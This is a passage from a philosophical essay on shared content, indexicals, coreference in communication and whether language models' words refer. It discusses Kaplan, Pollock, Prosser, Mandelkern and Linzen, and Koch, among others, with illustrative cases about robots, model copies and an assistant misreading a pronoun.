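| Different roles, same object (one drying the cup, one waiting for it) | Shared | Not shared | Not shared | Not shared |
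| Different roles, different objects (one holding a cup, one waiting for another) | Not shared | Not shared | Not shared | Not shared |

The pure role theory has trouble with the second row. If the red robot's cup is cracked and the green robot's is sound, then "the cup I am holding is cracked" is true when the red robot thinks it and false when the green robot does. Pollock required at minimum that people who believe the same thing are either all right or all wrong, and it's hard to see how a theory of content could do without this. In practice, if the red robot sent its representation to the green robot unaltered, and the green robot used it as its own, the green robot would throw away a sound cup.

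The third row is awkward for the Russellian view, because a thinker can think of one object under two roles without connecting them. Agre was reading a newspaper at an outdoor café and put his coffee mug on it to hold it down in the wind. When he picked up the mug to drink, the paper started to blow away. He suggests that after a mistake like this a person may begin to register that the cup he is drinking from is also the paperweight, which is the sort of premise Ralph lacked about Ortcutt.

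In the first row, only Pollock denies that the robots share a content. He can't rely on the duplicate argument here, because on Agre's account an agent can have only one *the-cup-I-am-drinking-from* at a time, and if the same holds for *the-cup-I-am-holding*, neither robot can have a second representation with the same role. He would need his other argument, which concerns the word "I".

### Kaplan's character and content

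Indexicals are words like "I", "here", "now" and "this", whose reference depends on the context of use. David Kaplan's theory of indexicals is "by far the most influential", according to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Demonstratives and Indexicals*. Kaplan's *Demonstratives* (1977) distinguishes two kinds of meaning, character and content. An expression's character is a rule that takes us from a context to a content. The character of "I", for instance, is roughly the rule that it refers to whoever is speaking. The content is what the speaker says in that context, and it is what we assess as true or false.

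The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy illustrates this with the sentence "I am female", which is false when Fred says it and true when Wilma does. The sentence has the same character both times but different content. If Wilma says "I am hungry" and Fred says to her "you are hungry", they express the same content using sentences with different characters.

Kaplan's contents are coarse enough that a rational thinker can accept and doubt the same one at once. The content of Wilma's remark involves Wilma herself but no particular way of thinking of her, so Kaplan needs character to explain what people do. He imagined identical twins, Castor and Pollux, who grow up under exactly matching conditions and whose brains scientists keep in matching states. Each says "My brother was born before I was". Their psychological states are the same, but their beliefs conflict and only one of them is right.

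For the café robots, Kaplan's character gives the same answers as the role theory, and his content gives the same answers as the Russellian theory. A large part of his theory's appeal is that it includes both, so we don't have to choose between them. But it leaves out some differences in how people think of things. On Kaplan's view, "Hesperus" and "Phosphorus" have the same character and the same content, so neither accounts for the difference Frege saw between them. Also, two people who each think "I am hungry" share a character, but they needn't agree about anything.

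### Does a capable robot need an "I"?

A de se thought is a thought about oneself as oneself. In *So You Think You Exist?*, Ismael and Pollock (2006) explain what is special about such thoughts with a story adapted from the philosopher John Perry. Rudolf Lingens wakes up in the Stanford library with amnesia. He reads a complete biography of Rudolf Lingens, including the part where Lingens wakes up in the library with amnesia, and feels sorry for the man. However much he learned from the biography, he still wouldn't know that *he* was Lingens.

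Ismael and Pollock argue that a sufficiently flexible robot would need non-descriptive representations of now, here and itself. A chess computer needs very little of this, because it only has to distinguish the current position from possible later ones. But a machine that reasons about how long things take has to represent times, and it needs a way to think of the present one. No description could do this, because it would have to change at every moment.

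The argument for "here" starts from vision. A robot with moving cameras sees objects as ahead of it, above it or to its left. It must be able to represent these places before it can form beliefs about any object, so it cannot define them by reference to objects. Its designers could have it locate everything relative to whatever fits a built-in description of its own body, but then it would have to give up everything it had learned by looking if it later discovered that nothing fitted the description.

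The need for "I" comes from goals and plans. A robot that has to keep its own battery charged could have a goal about "the first type 17 robot constructed" only if its designers could be certain this description would always pick it out. To plan, the robot must also learn what it can do, which means remembering what happened when *it* tried. Ismael and Pollock imagine a machine that watches a room through fixed ceiling cameras and controls several hands on electric carts. This machine does not need to think of itself as having a location, but it still has to find out which hands it controls.

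Teller (2012), in *Robots, Action, and the Essential Indexical*, describes robots that seem to manage without an "I". Each robot has its own colour and moves about on a grid with mirrors on all sides. A message board shows one instruction at a time, such as "Red-robot: move to B5". In one version, each robot has a register containing the name of its colour, and it carries out an instruction only if the names match. In the other version, a robot has no register, so it stamps its feet, looks in the mirrors to see what colour the stamping robot is, and compares that colour with the instruction. The robots can also use factual reports. When the board shows a report that the red robot is trailing sugar from a torn bag, the red robot patches the bag.

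The register is a weak counterexample, because the program treats whatever name it contains in a special way. Ismael and Pollock say of a similar built-in description that it "isn't really functioning descriptively". The foot-stamping robot is harder for them to answer, but it works only because there are mirrors everywhere, no two robots have the same colour and only one moves at a time. Ismael and Pollock concede that a machine may not need an "I" in such narrow, predictable conditions. Teller himself stresses that the robot's success depends in large part on its wiring, which connects the module that reads the message to one particular pair of feet. So a robot can act on information about itself without a symbol for "I", if something in its construction connects that information to its own body.

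### Believing the same thing of the same person

Pollock concluded that nobody else can have my "I" thoughts, because anyone else who thinks "I" is thinking of themselves. He extended this to most simple thoughts about our surroundings, because vision locates things relative to the person who sees them. This is his other reason for denying that the robots share a content when they carry the trophy. It applies even if each robot has exactly one representation of itself, since the two representations refer to different robots. The same reasoning is less persuasive for "now", since two people who think "now" at the same moment are thinking of the same time.

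The natural reply is that others can still believe the same thing of the same individual. When Wilma thinks "I am hungry" and Fred thinks "she is hungry", both believe of Wilma that she is hungry. They share what Kaplan calls a content, so either both are right or both are wrong.

Pollock could accept this. In discussing memory, he considers someone who knows on Monday that there will be an eclipse the next day and remembers on Tuesday that there will be one today. He writes that such a person is "believing the same thing about the same time", but thinking of the time differently, and he counts the two thoughts as different propositions. He could say the same of Fred and Wilma. The Lingens story supports his distinction, because Lingens was still lost while reading the biography, even though he, like every other reader, already believed of Lingens that he had woken in the library.

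The looser kind of sharing is enough for most conversations, as long as the hearer replaces the speaker's "I" with a reference to the speaker. The green robot can use the red robot's warning if it takes the warning to mean that the cup *the red robot* is holding is cracked.

### Two copies that say "I"

Suppose a company runs two copies of one language model. Copy A handles suppliers' invoices and copy B answers customers. They have the same weights, so they would use "I" in the same way if given the same prompt. The word's role is the same in both copies, at least if we describe it generally. Whether its referent is the same depends on what "I" refers to when a language model produces it.

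The word "I" might refer to the model, meaning the weights that both copies use. That fits a sentence like "my developers trained me on a large collection of text", which is true of both copies for the same reason. But suppose copy A writes "I have read the Hartley invoice" and copy B writes "I have not read the Hartley invoice", and both seem to be right. If "I" referred to the model in both sentences, and neither copy meant anything more specific by "read", the sentences would contradict each other. Each "I" more plausibly refers to the running copy or to the particular conversation.

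Perhaps there is no single answer. Ismael and Pollock compare "I" to the pointer on a satellite navigation device, which we could take to stand for the pointer itself, the device or the device's location. The device works equally well whichever we choose, so its workings don't settle the matter. Ismael and Pollock suggest that a robot's "I" might likewise do its job without referring to anything. If we assume that a strange machine's "I" does refer to something, they say, we have to rely on the machine's reports about its own persistence over time. Those reports are poor evidence in the case of a language model, which learned to use "I" from text written by people and from examples of how an assistant should talk.

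Pollock argued that only the person an "I" thought is about can think it. Whether this prevents the two copies from sharing "I" thoughts depends on what "I" refers to. If it refers to the running copy, the two copies are like Castor and Pollux, and neither can have the other's "I" thoughts, even if their prompts are identical and their internal states match. If it refers to the model, Pollock's reason no longer applies, because both copies are running what the thought is about. This second reading gives the strongest case for two thinkers sharing a de se content, though one could also say that there is only one thinker running in two copies.

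The company usually cares which copy "I" refers to. Suppose an employee pastes copy A's notes, including the line "I am waiting for Dana to reply", into copy B's prompt. If copy B takes "I" to refer to itself, it may wait for a message that will go to copy A. Copies that exchange internal states instead of text could make the same mistake.

The company could adopt something like Teller's register. It could name each copy in its prompt ("you are copy A") and have the copies write notes in the third person, such as "copy A is waiting for Dana to reply". This works as long as the names stay unique. If someone starts a third copy by duplicating copy A's entire prompt, two copies will be named "copy A", and both will wait for Dana.

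## Two viewers and the man on television: the same referent, a failed conversation

Two people can talk about the same man, and agree about him, without understanding each other. The standard example comes from Loar's *The semantics of singular terms* (1976). Smith and Jones see a certain man on the train every morning and have just been talking about him. They are watching a television interview, and neither realises that the man being interviewed is the man from the train. Smith says of the man on the screen, "He is a stockbroker." Jones thinks Smith is still talking about the man on the train.

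Jones has picked out the right man and believes of him exactly what Smith said, so if Smith is right, Jones is too. But Loar thought that Jones had failed to understand Smith, and philosophers who reject his explanation of this failure still tend to agree that it occurred.

### What Jones missed

Loar argued that a speaker communicates a way of thinking of the man as well as which man he means. Smith thought of him as the man on the screen and Jones thought of him as the man on the train, so Jones did not grasp the way of thinking that Smith was communicating. The failure can also be explained by functional role, since communication required the two men to have representations with matching roles and theirs differed. Jones's belief may lead him to ask the man for a share tip on the train tomorrow morning. Smith's won't, because it has no connection with anything he does on the train.

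Valente (2020), in *Thinking Alike*, discusses a simpler explanation by Ray Buchanan. According to Buchanan, Smith meant Jones to work out who "he" was from the fact that Smith was looking at the television. Jones worked it out from the earlier conversation instead, so he didn't recognise Smith's intention. Every theory of conversation needs speakers' intentions anyway, and Buchanan sees no reason to add modes of presentation to what Smith said. His supporting example is a man whose religion forbids him to speak or write for the day. The man draws a mountain to show a friend that he wants to see the film *Flat-top Mountain*. The friend mistakes the mountain for a cowboy hat, remembers that the film is a western, and arrives at the right film. The friend has misunderstood the drawing, yet Buchanan can't find any particular way of thinking of the film that it should have conveyed. Valente replies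 that there is an obvious candidate, since the drawing presents the film by way of a mountain. He prefers Buchanan's explanation because it assumes less, but thinks both explanations fit the cases.

Whether it matters how Jones identifies the man depends on what he and Smith know. In one of Valente's variations, Smith and Jones both know that the man on television is the man from the train, and each knows that the other knows. They have been discussing him for hours, sometimes pointing at the screen and sometimes recalling the train. Smith points and says "That man is a stockbroker", but Jones misses the gesture and thinks Smith is recalling the train. Jones still seems to have understood, and Smith would be pedantic to correct him.

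Elmar Unnsteinsson concluded from such variations that the original conversation failed because the men falsely believed that there were two people. But if Jones had noticed where Smith was looking, the conversation would have succeeded even though both men still held that belief. Valente suggests that when people learn that the two men they had in mind are the same person, they link or merge what they know about them, and from then on a speaker's intention allows the hearer to identify the man in either way.

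### True belief and knowledge

Heck (1995) asks in *The Sense of Communication* why a hearer has to get the referent right. Suppose Tony tells Alex that George Orwell wrote *1984*. Tony thinks of Orwell as the author of *Animal Farm*, and Alex thinks of him as someone who wrote about the Spanish Civil War. Many philosophers hold that Alex understands as long as she has the right man in mind, however she thinks of him. Heck finds only one good argument for this. We form beliefs by accepting what other people say. If Alex has the right man in mind, her belief will be true whenever Tony's is, but otherwise she might get a false belief from a true statement.

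By this standard, nothing went wrong between Smith and Jones. Heck thinks the standard is too low, because we want knowledge from each other and not only true beliefs. Jones doesn't know that the man on the train is a stockbroker. If someone else had been interviewed, Jones would have formed the same belief for the same reason, even though Smith would have said nothing about the man on the train.

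In *Communication and Knowledge*, a reply to critics, Heck (1996) admitted having done little to defend the step from true belief to knowledge. In the original article, Heck had suggested only that, even if we ultimately want true beliefs, we can get them only by passing on knowledge, or at least justified belief. Peter Pagin, whom Valente quotes, calls the idea that communication exists to transfer knowledge "a piece of metaphysical speculation". Still, we can see what is wrong with Jones's method without deciding what communication is for. If Jones keeps interpreting "he" this way, he will sooner or later believe of one man something that is true only of another.

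The critics, Alex Byrne and Michael Thau, describe a case in which Alex and Tony, each unaware of what the other is doing, decide to call the amnesiac in Room 101 "Winston". Alex then says in Tony's hearing, "Winston will never recover", and Tony believes it. Byrne and Thau hold that Tony has understood Alex but has not gained knowledge, so understanding doesn't guarantee that knowledge is passed on. Heck denies that Tony has understood. If Tony had chosen the name "Wilson" and concluded that Wilson will never recover, nobody would say that he had understood, and it shouldn't matter that two independently invented names happen to sound alike.

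If Heck is right, this case is as much a problem for the role theory as for the view that reference is enough. Tony and Alex think of the same man by the same description, so their representations match as closely as the role theory could require. People can also understand each other without such a match, as Ines and Walter did from opposite ends of the van. Tony and Jones both lack the right kind of connection between the speaker's representation and their own.

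### A connection that needs no premise

Prosser describes this connection by starting with a single thinker. He compares three pieces of reasoning, to which we can give names:

| Direct | Broken | Interpreted |
|---|---|---|
| Hesperus is bright. | Hesperus is bright. | Hesperus is bright. |
| Hesperus is a planet. | Phosphorus is a planet. | The word "Hesperus" in the line above stands for Hesperus, so Hesperus is bright. |
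| So there is a bright planet. | So there is a bright planet. | Hesperus is a planet. |
| | | So there is a bright planet. |

The direct inference trades on identity, while the broken one needs the further premise that Hesperus is Phosphorus. In the interpreted inference, the thinker has begun to doubt what her own earlier word referred to, and has to interpret it as she would a stranger's.

Communication between people can resemble either the direct or the interpreted inference. In what Prosser calls interpretive communication, a hearer reasons that this speaker uses "Hesperus" to mean Hesperus, that she has called it bright, and therefore that Hesperus is bright. If he is wrong about what she means, he can end up with a true belief only by luck. Prosser doesn't count this as sharing a mode of presentation. In transparent communication, the hearer needs no premise about what the speaker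 means. Prosser's example is a man who can't tell beeches from elms and hears from an expert that beech trees are tall. The man can't sensibly wonder whether she uses "beech" for beeches, because he has no independent idea of what a beech is. He uses the word for whatever other speakers use it for, so he can trade on identity between her word and his own.

This works for "that" and "he" as well, as long as people recognise which uses belong together. Suppose two people are watching a wasp, and the one who pointed it out loses track of it and has to ask the other whether the wasp they see now is the one they were talking about. Prosser says keeping track of the referent can be a team effort.

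He also insists that trading on identity never rests on an assumption that two words have the same referent. When it goes wrong, some other assumption is false. Loar's story supports him. Smith's "he" did have the same referent as the "he" of the earlier conversation, but Jones wrongly assumed that Smith was still on the same subject.

However, a guarantee of sameness can't be the whole explanation. Valente imagines Dolores travelling in a country whose language she doesn't know. Whenever she hears a local make a sound, she introduces a symbol for whatever that sound refers to. If the sound was a word, her symbol is certain to have the same referent, but Dolores has understood nothing. To understand it, she would need to know at least what sort of word it was and roughly what the conversation was about.

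Laura and François Schroeter hold a view much like Prosser's. They emphasise that two uses of a word can seem obviously to be about the same thing, whether the words are our own or other people's, and they think this impression can mislead even a careful thinker. Suppose someone moved years ago, without knowing it, to a perfect duplicate of Earth. She remembers that a friend hated swimming, sees the friend's double enjoying the water, and concludes that her friend has changed. Laura Schroeter holds that the memory is still about the original friend, so the inference treats two people as one. Prosser replies that after long enough, all of the woman's thoughts are about the people around her now. Pollock said much the same about the man who came home to his lover's twin.

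### A basic relation, or something speakers take for granted?

Pinillos, in *Coreference and Meaning*, looks for the marks of coordination in sentences such as "The Prime Minister personally invited Smith, but he didn't show up", where "he" is Smith. He finds three:

- Anyone who understands the sentence can see that the Prime Minister invited someone who didn't show up.
- If Pecos thinks what the sentence says, then Pecos thinks that the Prime Minister invited someone who didn't show up.
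- Anyone who fully understands the sentence knows that "Smith" and "he" refer to the same person if both refer at all.

Pinillos argues that we can't explain these marks by saying that the speaker presupposes that the words have one referent, because people can presuppose things they don't know. An intention that the words have one referent isn't enough either. Someone who points at a man and says "I am only guessing that he is the murderer" may intend "he" and "the murderer" to have one referent, and succeed, without knowing that they do. Pinillos concludes that a theory of meaning has to treat the relation as basic and describe it with axioms.

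García-Carpintero defends the explanation by presupposition. On his account, two expressions are coordinated if together they convey the presupposition that they have the same referent, if either has one. He thinks people ought to know what they presuppose, just as they ought to know what they assert. But they can presuppose or assert something without knowing it, so two expressions can be coordinated even when the knowledge that coordination calls for is missing.

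He illustrates this with the reverse of Loar's case. Wally points at Udo and says that he needs a haircut. Zach means to agree but is looking at somebody else, and replies, "He sure does." The conversation goes smoothly and seems to be about one man, though Zach's "he" may well refer to the other man. García-Carpintero holds that Zach's words still convey the presupposition of a single referent, which explains why neither speaker notices anything odd. Pinillos's knowledge condition would rule out coordination here, so it doesn't explain why the conversation goes smoothly. García-Carpintero's account implies that Jones, in the Smith and Jones case, presupposed something true that he didn't know, which agrees with Heck's diagnosis.

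### Picking up another speaker's word

Robert Brandom, in *Making It Explicit* (1994), accepts the holism that troubled Pollock, on which a word's role differs from person to person because their other beliefs differ. He thinks people communicate despite this by keeping track of both the speaker's commitments and their own, and moving between them.

They do this partly with pronouns. If Ana says "The surgeon by the window used to live next door to me", Ben can answer, "He's a vet, but he lived next door to me too." Ben's "he" takes its referent from Ana's phrase, although Ben rejects her description. Linguists call this dependence of one expression on another anaphora, and Brandom stresses that the two expressions can come from different speakers.

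People also restate each other's claims de re. Ben could use words Ana would accept and report that she believes the surgeon by the window used to live next door to her. Or he could say that she believes *of our vet* that he used to live next door to her. On Brandom's account, Ben himself is responsible for the words "our vet". The second report is useful to listeners who know the man only as the vet, because they can then tell which of their own beliefs to combine with Ana's claim.

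Suppose Ruth is also watching television with Smith and Jones, and knows that the man on the screen is the man from the train. She can say that Smith believes of the man on the train that he is a stockbroker. Jones could say the same thing, and it would be true, but he wouldn't be justified in saying it, because the report replaces "the man on the screen" with "the man on the train" and he has no reason to think they are the same man. He doesn't notice the replacement because he took Smith's "he" to depend on their earlier conversation.

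Brandom therefore explains how people can still use each other's claims when a word has a different role for each of them. But on his account, there is no neutral statement of what Smith said. We can state it as Smith would or as Ruth would, but either way we rely on somebody's beliefs about which descriptions fit the same man.

### One representation linked to two

Coordination would break the tie in Pollock's duplicate argument if Tomas had formed his representation of the first sailor while listening to Nora. Prosser says that on a role theory a shared mode of presentation is "a coincidence of individual achievements". On his own theory, two people share a mode of presentation because of the interaction between them.

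However, a single representation can have links to two others. Kripke's example of Paderewski, whom one man takes for two people, shows how. A chapter that Valente wrote with a colleague turns it into a puzzle about understanding. At a concert Wendy, who knows that the pianist and the politician are one man, tells Peter that Paderewski has musical talent, and Peter agrees. Later she says the same thing at a political rally. Peter thinks that she means some other Paderewski, a politician, and disagrees, because he doubts that politicians are ever musical. Four plausible claims now conflict:

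1. Wendy expresses the same thought both times.
2. Peter understands her both times.
3. To understand a speaker is to think the thought that she expresses.
4. Nobody can rationally accept and reject the same thought.

The first three claims imply that both of Peter's thoughts are identical to Wendy's, and so to each other. But Peter accepts one and rejects the other without being irrational.

The chapter also tells the story without a name, to meet the objection that Peter doesn't understand Wendy because he takes one name for two. Wendy says "You have musical talent" to a man at a party, and says it again a few hours later when the same man is on stage at the rally. Peter fails to recognise him, but he knows what "you" means and can see whom she is addressing. Wendy may have known about both of the man's careers from the start and kept a single file on him, so the failure can't be explained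 just by saying that she expresses two thoughts, one from a file for the pianist and one from a file for the politician. Valente and his co-author tentatively reject the third claim, which brings them close to Pollock's view that a hearer's thought need only be suitably related to the speaker's.

The case is also a problem for the view that sharing a content is the same thing as being coordinated. Each of Peter's representations is coordinated with Wendy's, but Peter's are not coordinated with each other. So coordination is not transitive, whereas sameness of content must be. This is Pollock's argument again, applied to links between speakers instead of matching roles.

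The same thing can happen within one train of thought. Pinillos imagines astronomers who debate whether to investigate both Hesperus and Phosphorus, discover that they are one planet, and send probes "there". The word "there" takes up both names, which were not coordinated with each other. Confused speakers can even link careful speakers who mean different things. García-Carpintero discusses the name "Madagascar", which Europeans reportedly picked up from people who used it for part of the African mainland. The Europeans applied it to the island while intending to keep its old referent. On his account, the name at first failed to refer when the Europeans used it and later came to refer to the island. Each generation thought it was using its predecessors' name, but the first and last speakers in the chain mean different places.

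Sam Cumming avoids the problem by requiring a one-to-one pairing between two people's representations, so Wendy and Peter don't share a content. Valente and Víctor Verdejo think this is too strict. They imagine that Paderewski himself overhears some people at a concert saying that tonight's pianist is not as good as Paderewski. He is too modest to think they mean him, and assumes there is another pianist of that name. The speakers are in fact his closest friends. He now has two representations of himself and they have one of him, so on Cumming's account he no longer shares a content with them when he uses his own name.

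Others have tried to extend sharing to a whole community, so that people share a content if a chain of links connects them. This makes the problem worse, because a chain through Wendy connects Peter's two representations.

Prosser accepts that the relation is not transitive, and compares modes of presentation to persons. Some philosophers hold that a person is, strictly speaking, a momentary stage, and that "I was once a child" is true because the present stage is connected in the right way to an earlier one. Prosser thinks that "they share a mode of presentation" can be true in a similar way, even if there is no single item that both people have. García-Carpintero doesn't need such an item either. He holds that what speakers assert about an object concerns the object itself, and that coordination belongs to what they presuppose.

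These replies defend coordination, but they don't show that it amounts to shared content in the strict sense. When nobody has mistaken one thing for two, or two for one, the difference rarely matters, and people can talk as if they all had the same thought. Pollock is still right that nothing guarantees a single content, though coordinated speakers have more in common than a referent.

Coordination theories also have trouble with people who have never been in contact. Valente and Verdejo suppose that Atlantis existed, that its inhabitants never met anyone else, and that they vanished without trace. It seems that the Atlanteans could still have agreed or disagreed with the Greeks about many things. A role theory can allow for this, since both peoples could have shared a content by thinking of Venus as the bright body in the evening sky, but a pure coordination theory can't, because no chain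 of links joins them. Two copies of one language model that have never exchanged a message are in the same position.

Coordinated thinkers also don't always act alike. Someone who knows that it is noon can coordinate "now" with "noon", but the thought that the meeting starts *now* is what makes her run. Prosser can explain this by separating her belief that the meeting starts at noon, which a colleague in another time zone may share, from her belief that it is now noon. Valente and Verdejo reply that the second belief raises the same difficulty. They conclude that a full account will also need something from the role theories.

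### The right tenant by the wrong route

Lena manages a block of flats with a language-model assistant that can read her mail and book repairs. They have been discussing Mr Hale in flat 6, who wants to keep a dog. Lena then opens an email from a man who says his boiler has stopped working. The email is unsigned, and she doesn't recognise the address. She writes to the assistant, "Send him a plumber on Monday," and expects it to find out who sent the email. The assistant takes "him" to be Mr Hale and books a plumber for flat 6.

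As it happens, Mr Hale wrote the email from an account at work. The plumber mends the boiler, and anyone who checks the booking will find the right tenant and day. But if the tenant of flat 9 had sent the email, the plumber would still have gone to flat 6. Lena and the assistant had the same man in mind, but she could not have relied on the assistant to have in mind the man she meant.

The assistant could have answered, "I'll send a plumber to Mr Hale in flat 6." Lena, who thinks Mr Hale has a dog problem and working heating, would have replied that she meant the man who wrote about the boiler. One of them could then have looked up the email address in the tenants' records. Once they both knew that Mr Hale had sent the email, it would no longer have mattered whether the assistant identified him through the email or through the conversation about the dog.

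## "Peano" in a language model: names inherited from text

Lena's assistant could find out who Mr Hale was from her mail and the tenants' records. But a language model learns most names from its training text, without any dealings with the people they belong to. A model that writes about the Italian mathematician Giuseppe Peano, who died in 1932, has never met him, but nearly everyone now alive can refer to him without having met him either.

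### Luke and the ants

Mandelkern and Linzen (2024), in *Do Language Models' Words Refer?*, compare two ways of producing the sentence "Peano proved that arithmetic is incomplete". In one, ants wandering through the sand at a picnic happen to trace it out. In the other, a logic student called Luke texts it to you. The ants haven't said anything, but Luke has said something false, because Gödel proved this, not Peano.

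Suppose Luke had never heard of Peano until he read an article consisting of one sentence, "In 1931, Peano proved that arithmetic is incomplete", which he then repeated in a message. Apart from trivial beliefs, such as that people call this man "Peano", Luke's only belief about him is false, and it happens to be true of Gödel. If Luke's beliefs determined whom he was referring to, his message would be a true statement about Gödel. In fact it is a false statement about Peano, because Luke got the name from a community whose use of it leads back to Peano. This is an example of Kripke's causal-historical chain, though Luke knows less about the person he names than speakers usually do.

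Now suppose developers train a model on the same article, and the model writes that Peano proved the incompleteness of arithmetic. Sceptics argue that its word "Peano" can't refer to anyone, because the model receives only strings of symbols and the shape of a string doesn't determine what it stands for. Mandelkern and Linzen reply that people wrote those strings while using "Peano" to refer to Peano, and that this history can fix the reference even if the model has no access to it. Luke has no access to it either, and he is wrong about who Peano was, but he still refers to Peano. On this externalist view, what a word refers to depends partly on facts outside the speaker's head.

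On this view, whether a model can refer to Peano depends on whether it belongs to the community that uses his name, not on what it knows about him. Mandelkern and Linzen think that a model's ability to converse in ordinary ways is some evidence that the model belongs, but they don't claim to have a decisive argument.

They also imagine Izzy, who has lived since birth in a sensory deprivation chamber. His only contact with the world is a screen that displays text and responds to his brainwaves. If Izzy learned to converse and wrote that Peano proved incompleteness, most people would say he had referred to Peano. The case suggests that a speaker can refer to things having perceived only text. However, Izzy has wishes and intentions (one of his messages is "Get me out of here!"), so someone who thinks reference requires intentions can agree about Izzy and still deny that a model's words refer.

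### Training as a link in the chain

Kripke required each new user of a name to intend to keep its reference. Koch, in *Babbling Stochastic Parrots?*, assumes that language models have no mental states, and therefore no intentions, but argues that their words refer anyway.

He starts by asking what Kripke's requirement demands of someone like Luke. It could demand one of three things:

- a de re intention, in which Luke intends, of Peano himself, to use the name for him
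- a de dicto intention to use the name for whomever other people use it for
- only that Luke does not intend to use the name differently

Koch thinks that requiring the de re intention is too demanding, because Luke would have to know who Peano is, and the point of Kripke's theory was that he needn't. He also notes that people use familiar names automatically. Once Luke has learned the name, it is enough that he doesn't decide to use it for someone else. But when he first learns it, something has to tie his future uses to other people's past ones, and in humans the de dicto intention plausibly does this.

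Koch argues that a language model carries on using names as people did because developers train it to predict the words that people actually wrote. A model without intentions can't decide to use a name differently, as Kripke's speaker could by calling his aardvark "Napoleon". Koch concludes that names in a model's output refer to the same things as ours. He extends this to words for kinds of thing, such as "gold" and "money". He grants that developers could train a system to depart from human usage, so his conclusion depends on how they train models in practice.

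Koch also considers Gareth Evans's rival theory, on which a name refers to the main causal source of the information a speaker associates with it. Koch assumes that a model has no beliefs about Peano, but it does store statistics about the words that surround his name. These come from texts by people whose own information came, directly or indirectly, from Peano. So the name would refer to him on Evans's theory too.

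### Must a borrower intend to defer?

In *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless*, Hattiangadi and Schoubye (2025) think that Kripke's requirement can't be replaced in this way. They argue that a speaker who doesn't intend to defer to others gives a name either a new reference or none.

The intention they mean need not be conscious. Suppose Lucy reads about Peano on a web page and forms a concept of him. If this concept later causes her to say "Peano", she is implicitly deferring to the page's author. If she then names her pet aardvark Peano, she needs a second concept. Whether she is talking about the man or the aardvark then depends on which concept causes her to say the name.

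Hattiangadi and Schoubye argue that a model has nothing like Lucy's concepts. The software splits text into tokens that needn't correspond to words, and the model receives the same numerical code for "bat" whether the text is about cricket or caves. Its training concerns only which tokens follow which, so if it has any implicit beliefs, they are about tokens. The same goes for names that many people share. Suppose a bank's model tells a customer called Muhammad his credit score, and most of the Muhammads in its training text were a famous boxer. An externalist who holds that a name refers to its main causal source must say the model is referring to the boxer. Hattiangadi and Schoubye think it isn't referring to anyone. In their view, we pretend that a competent speaker wrote the message and read a meaning into it, which they call ersatz meaning. They accept that we can learn truths in this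 way.

The argument about codes is weak because it describes only the first step of the computation. As the network processes a sentence, its internal states come to depend on the surrounding words. Mandelkern and Linzen cite research on BERT, an early language model, which found separate clusters of internal states for the different senses of an ambiguous word. A model could therefore have one state for the boxer and another for the customer, much as Lucy has one concept for the man and another for the aardvark. Training also involves more than which tokens follow which, since developers reward models for answers that people judge accurate or helpful. This weakens the case for ruling out intentions in models, though it doesn't prove that models have them.

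Hattiangadi and Schoubye also imagine a community whose language has the grammar of English but very different meanings. If its texts had the same statistics as ours, a model trained on them would have the same weights and produce the same outputs. They infer that models respond to statistics and not to meaning. But an externalist would expect that people, too, could be in the same internal state and mean different things. If the article's "Peano" had traced back to some other man, Luke's brain could have been exactly as it is now, and he would have referred to that other man.

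The dispute is then about whether a name can keep its reference when it passes through something that has no intentions. Hattiangadi and Schoubye allow that it sometimes can. They agree that a photocopy of Rachel Carson's *Silent Spring* is meaningful, because the copier preserves what Carson wrote, but they deny that models preserve meaning in this way. A model does write new sentences, some of them false, but Luke could also write a new, false sentence about Peano, and the name would still refer to Peano. Koch's view seems more plausible here, at least for names that a model uses much as its training text did.

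### Water and oxygen

Ostertag, in *Language Models and Externalism*, questions whether a word's history is what makes it refer. He discusses Hilary Putnam's Twin Earth thought experiment, which Mandelkern and Linzen also use. Twin Earth is just like Earth, except that its rivers contain XYZ instead of H2O, a different substance that looks and tastes the same. Before anyone knew any chemistry, people on the two planets had the same beliefs about what they called "water", but the word referred to H2O on Earth and to XYZ on Twin Earth. Mandelkern and Linzen explain this difference by the word's history, which involved a different substance on each planet.

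Ostertag replies that a good explanation has to cite a difference. Suppose John has paresis, a disease that develops in about one in ten people with untreated syphilis, and José and Maryan don't. If John is the only one of the three who had untreated syphilis, that explains why he got paresis and they didn't. It wouldn't explain why he got it and someone else with untreated syphilis didn't. Similarly, the history of "water" explains why the word refers to H2O and not to XYZ. But it doesn't explain why the word refers to H2O and not to oxygen, because whenever people encountered H2O they also encountered oxygen.

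Ostertag considers whether deference to experts could supply the missing difference. On this proposal, we defer to chemists, who supposedly use "water" only in the presence of pure H2O. But chemists also ask for a glass of drinking water, and what they count as water in the laboratory varies with the experiment. Ordinary speakers would have to defer to only the right uses, and Ostertag doubts that a theory that leaves out beliefs and abilities can explain how they do it.

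We could raise the same difficulty about Peano, since anyone who met him also saw his beard. Presumably the name refers to the whole man because the people who gave it to him meant to name a person. So Ostertag seems right that history alone doesn't fix reference. But this problem concerns how a name first gets its referent. By the time developers train a model, "Peano" already refers to Peano, and the model only has to inherit the name.

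Ostertag doesn't think inheritance is easy either, because on his reading of Kripke every link in the chain requires an intention. He accepts that models' words could refer if models had such intentions, or if deference were unnecessary, but he doubts that either condition holds.

### Do words refer, or only people?

Baggio and Murphy, in *On the referential capacity of language models*, object that reference takes a much larger cognitive system than a language model has. In people, grammar works together with concepts, general knowledge and an understanding of what others intend, and speakers have a place in physical and social space. They argue that the externalist's examples obscure this because names and words like "water" are special cases. It is hard to say what object "democracy" or "love" could be traced back to, or what "here" refers to when a model writes it. They agree with the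 philosopher P. F. Strawson that people, rather than words, refer to things.

These are good reasons not to base a whole theory of meaning on names, but they don't show that "Peano" fails to refer. Baggio and Murphy want to say that "Peano taught in Bologna" is false when a model writes it. Otherwise, only readers' interpretations of the sentence would be true or false. So they propose that a model's text can be *about* Peano even though neither the model nor its words refer to him. It's unclear how much disagreement remains. If the sentence is about Peano and is false because of where he taught, it has most of what Mandelkern and Linzen wanted from reference.

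Baggio and Murphy also imagine a model that becomes as fluent as one trained on Wikipedia by learning only from photographs of ant trails that happen to spell out English sentences. They think this would obviously have no philosophical significance. An externalist can agree that this model's "Peano" wouldn't refer to Peano, because no ant ever used his name. The Wikipedia model's "Peano" would refer to him, even in an identical sentence.

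### Saying words without understanding them

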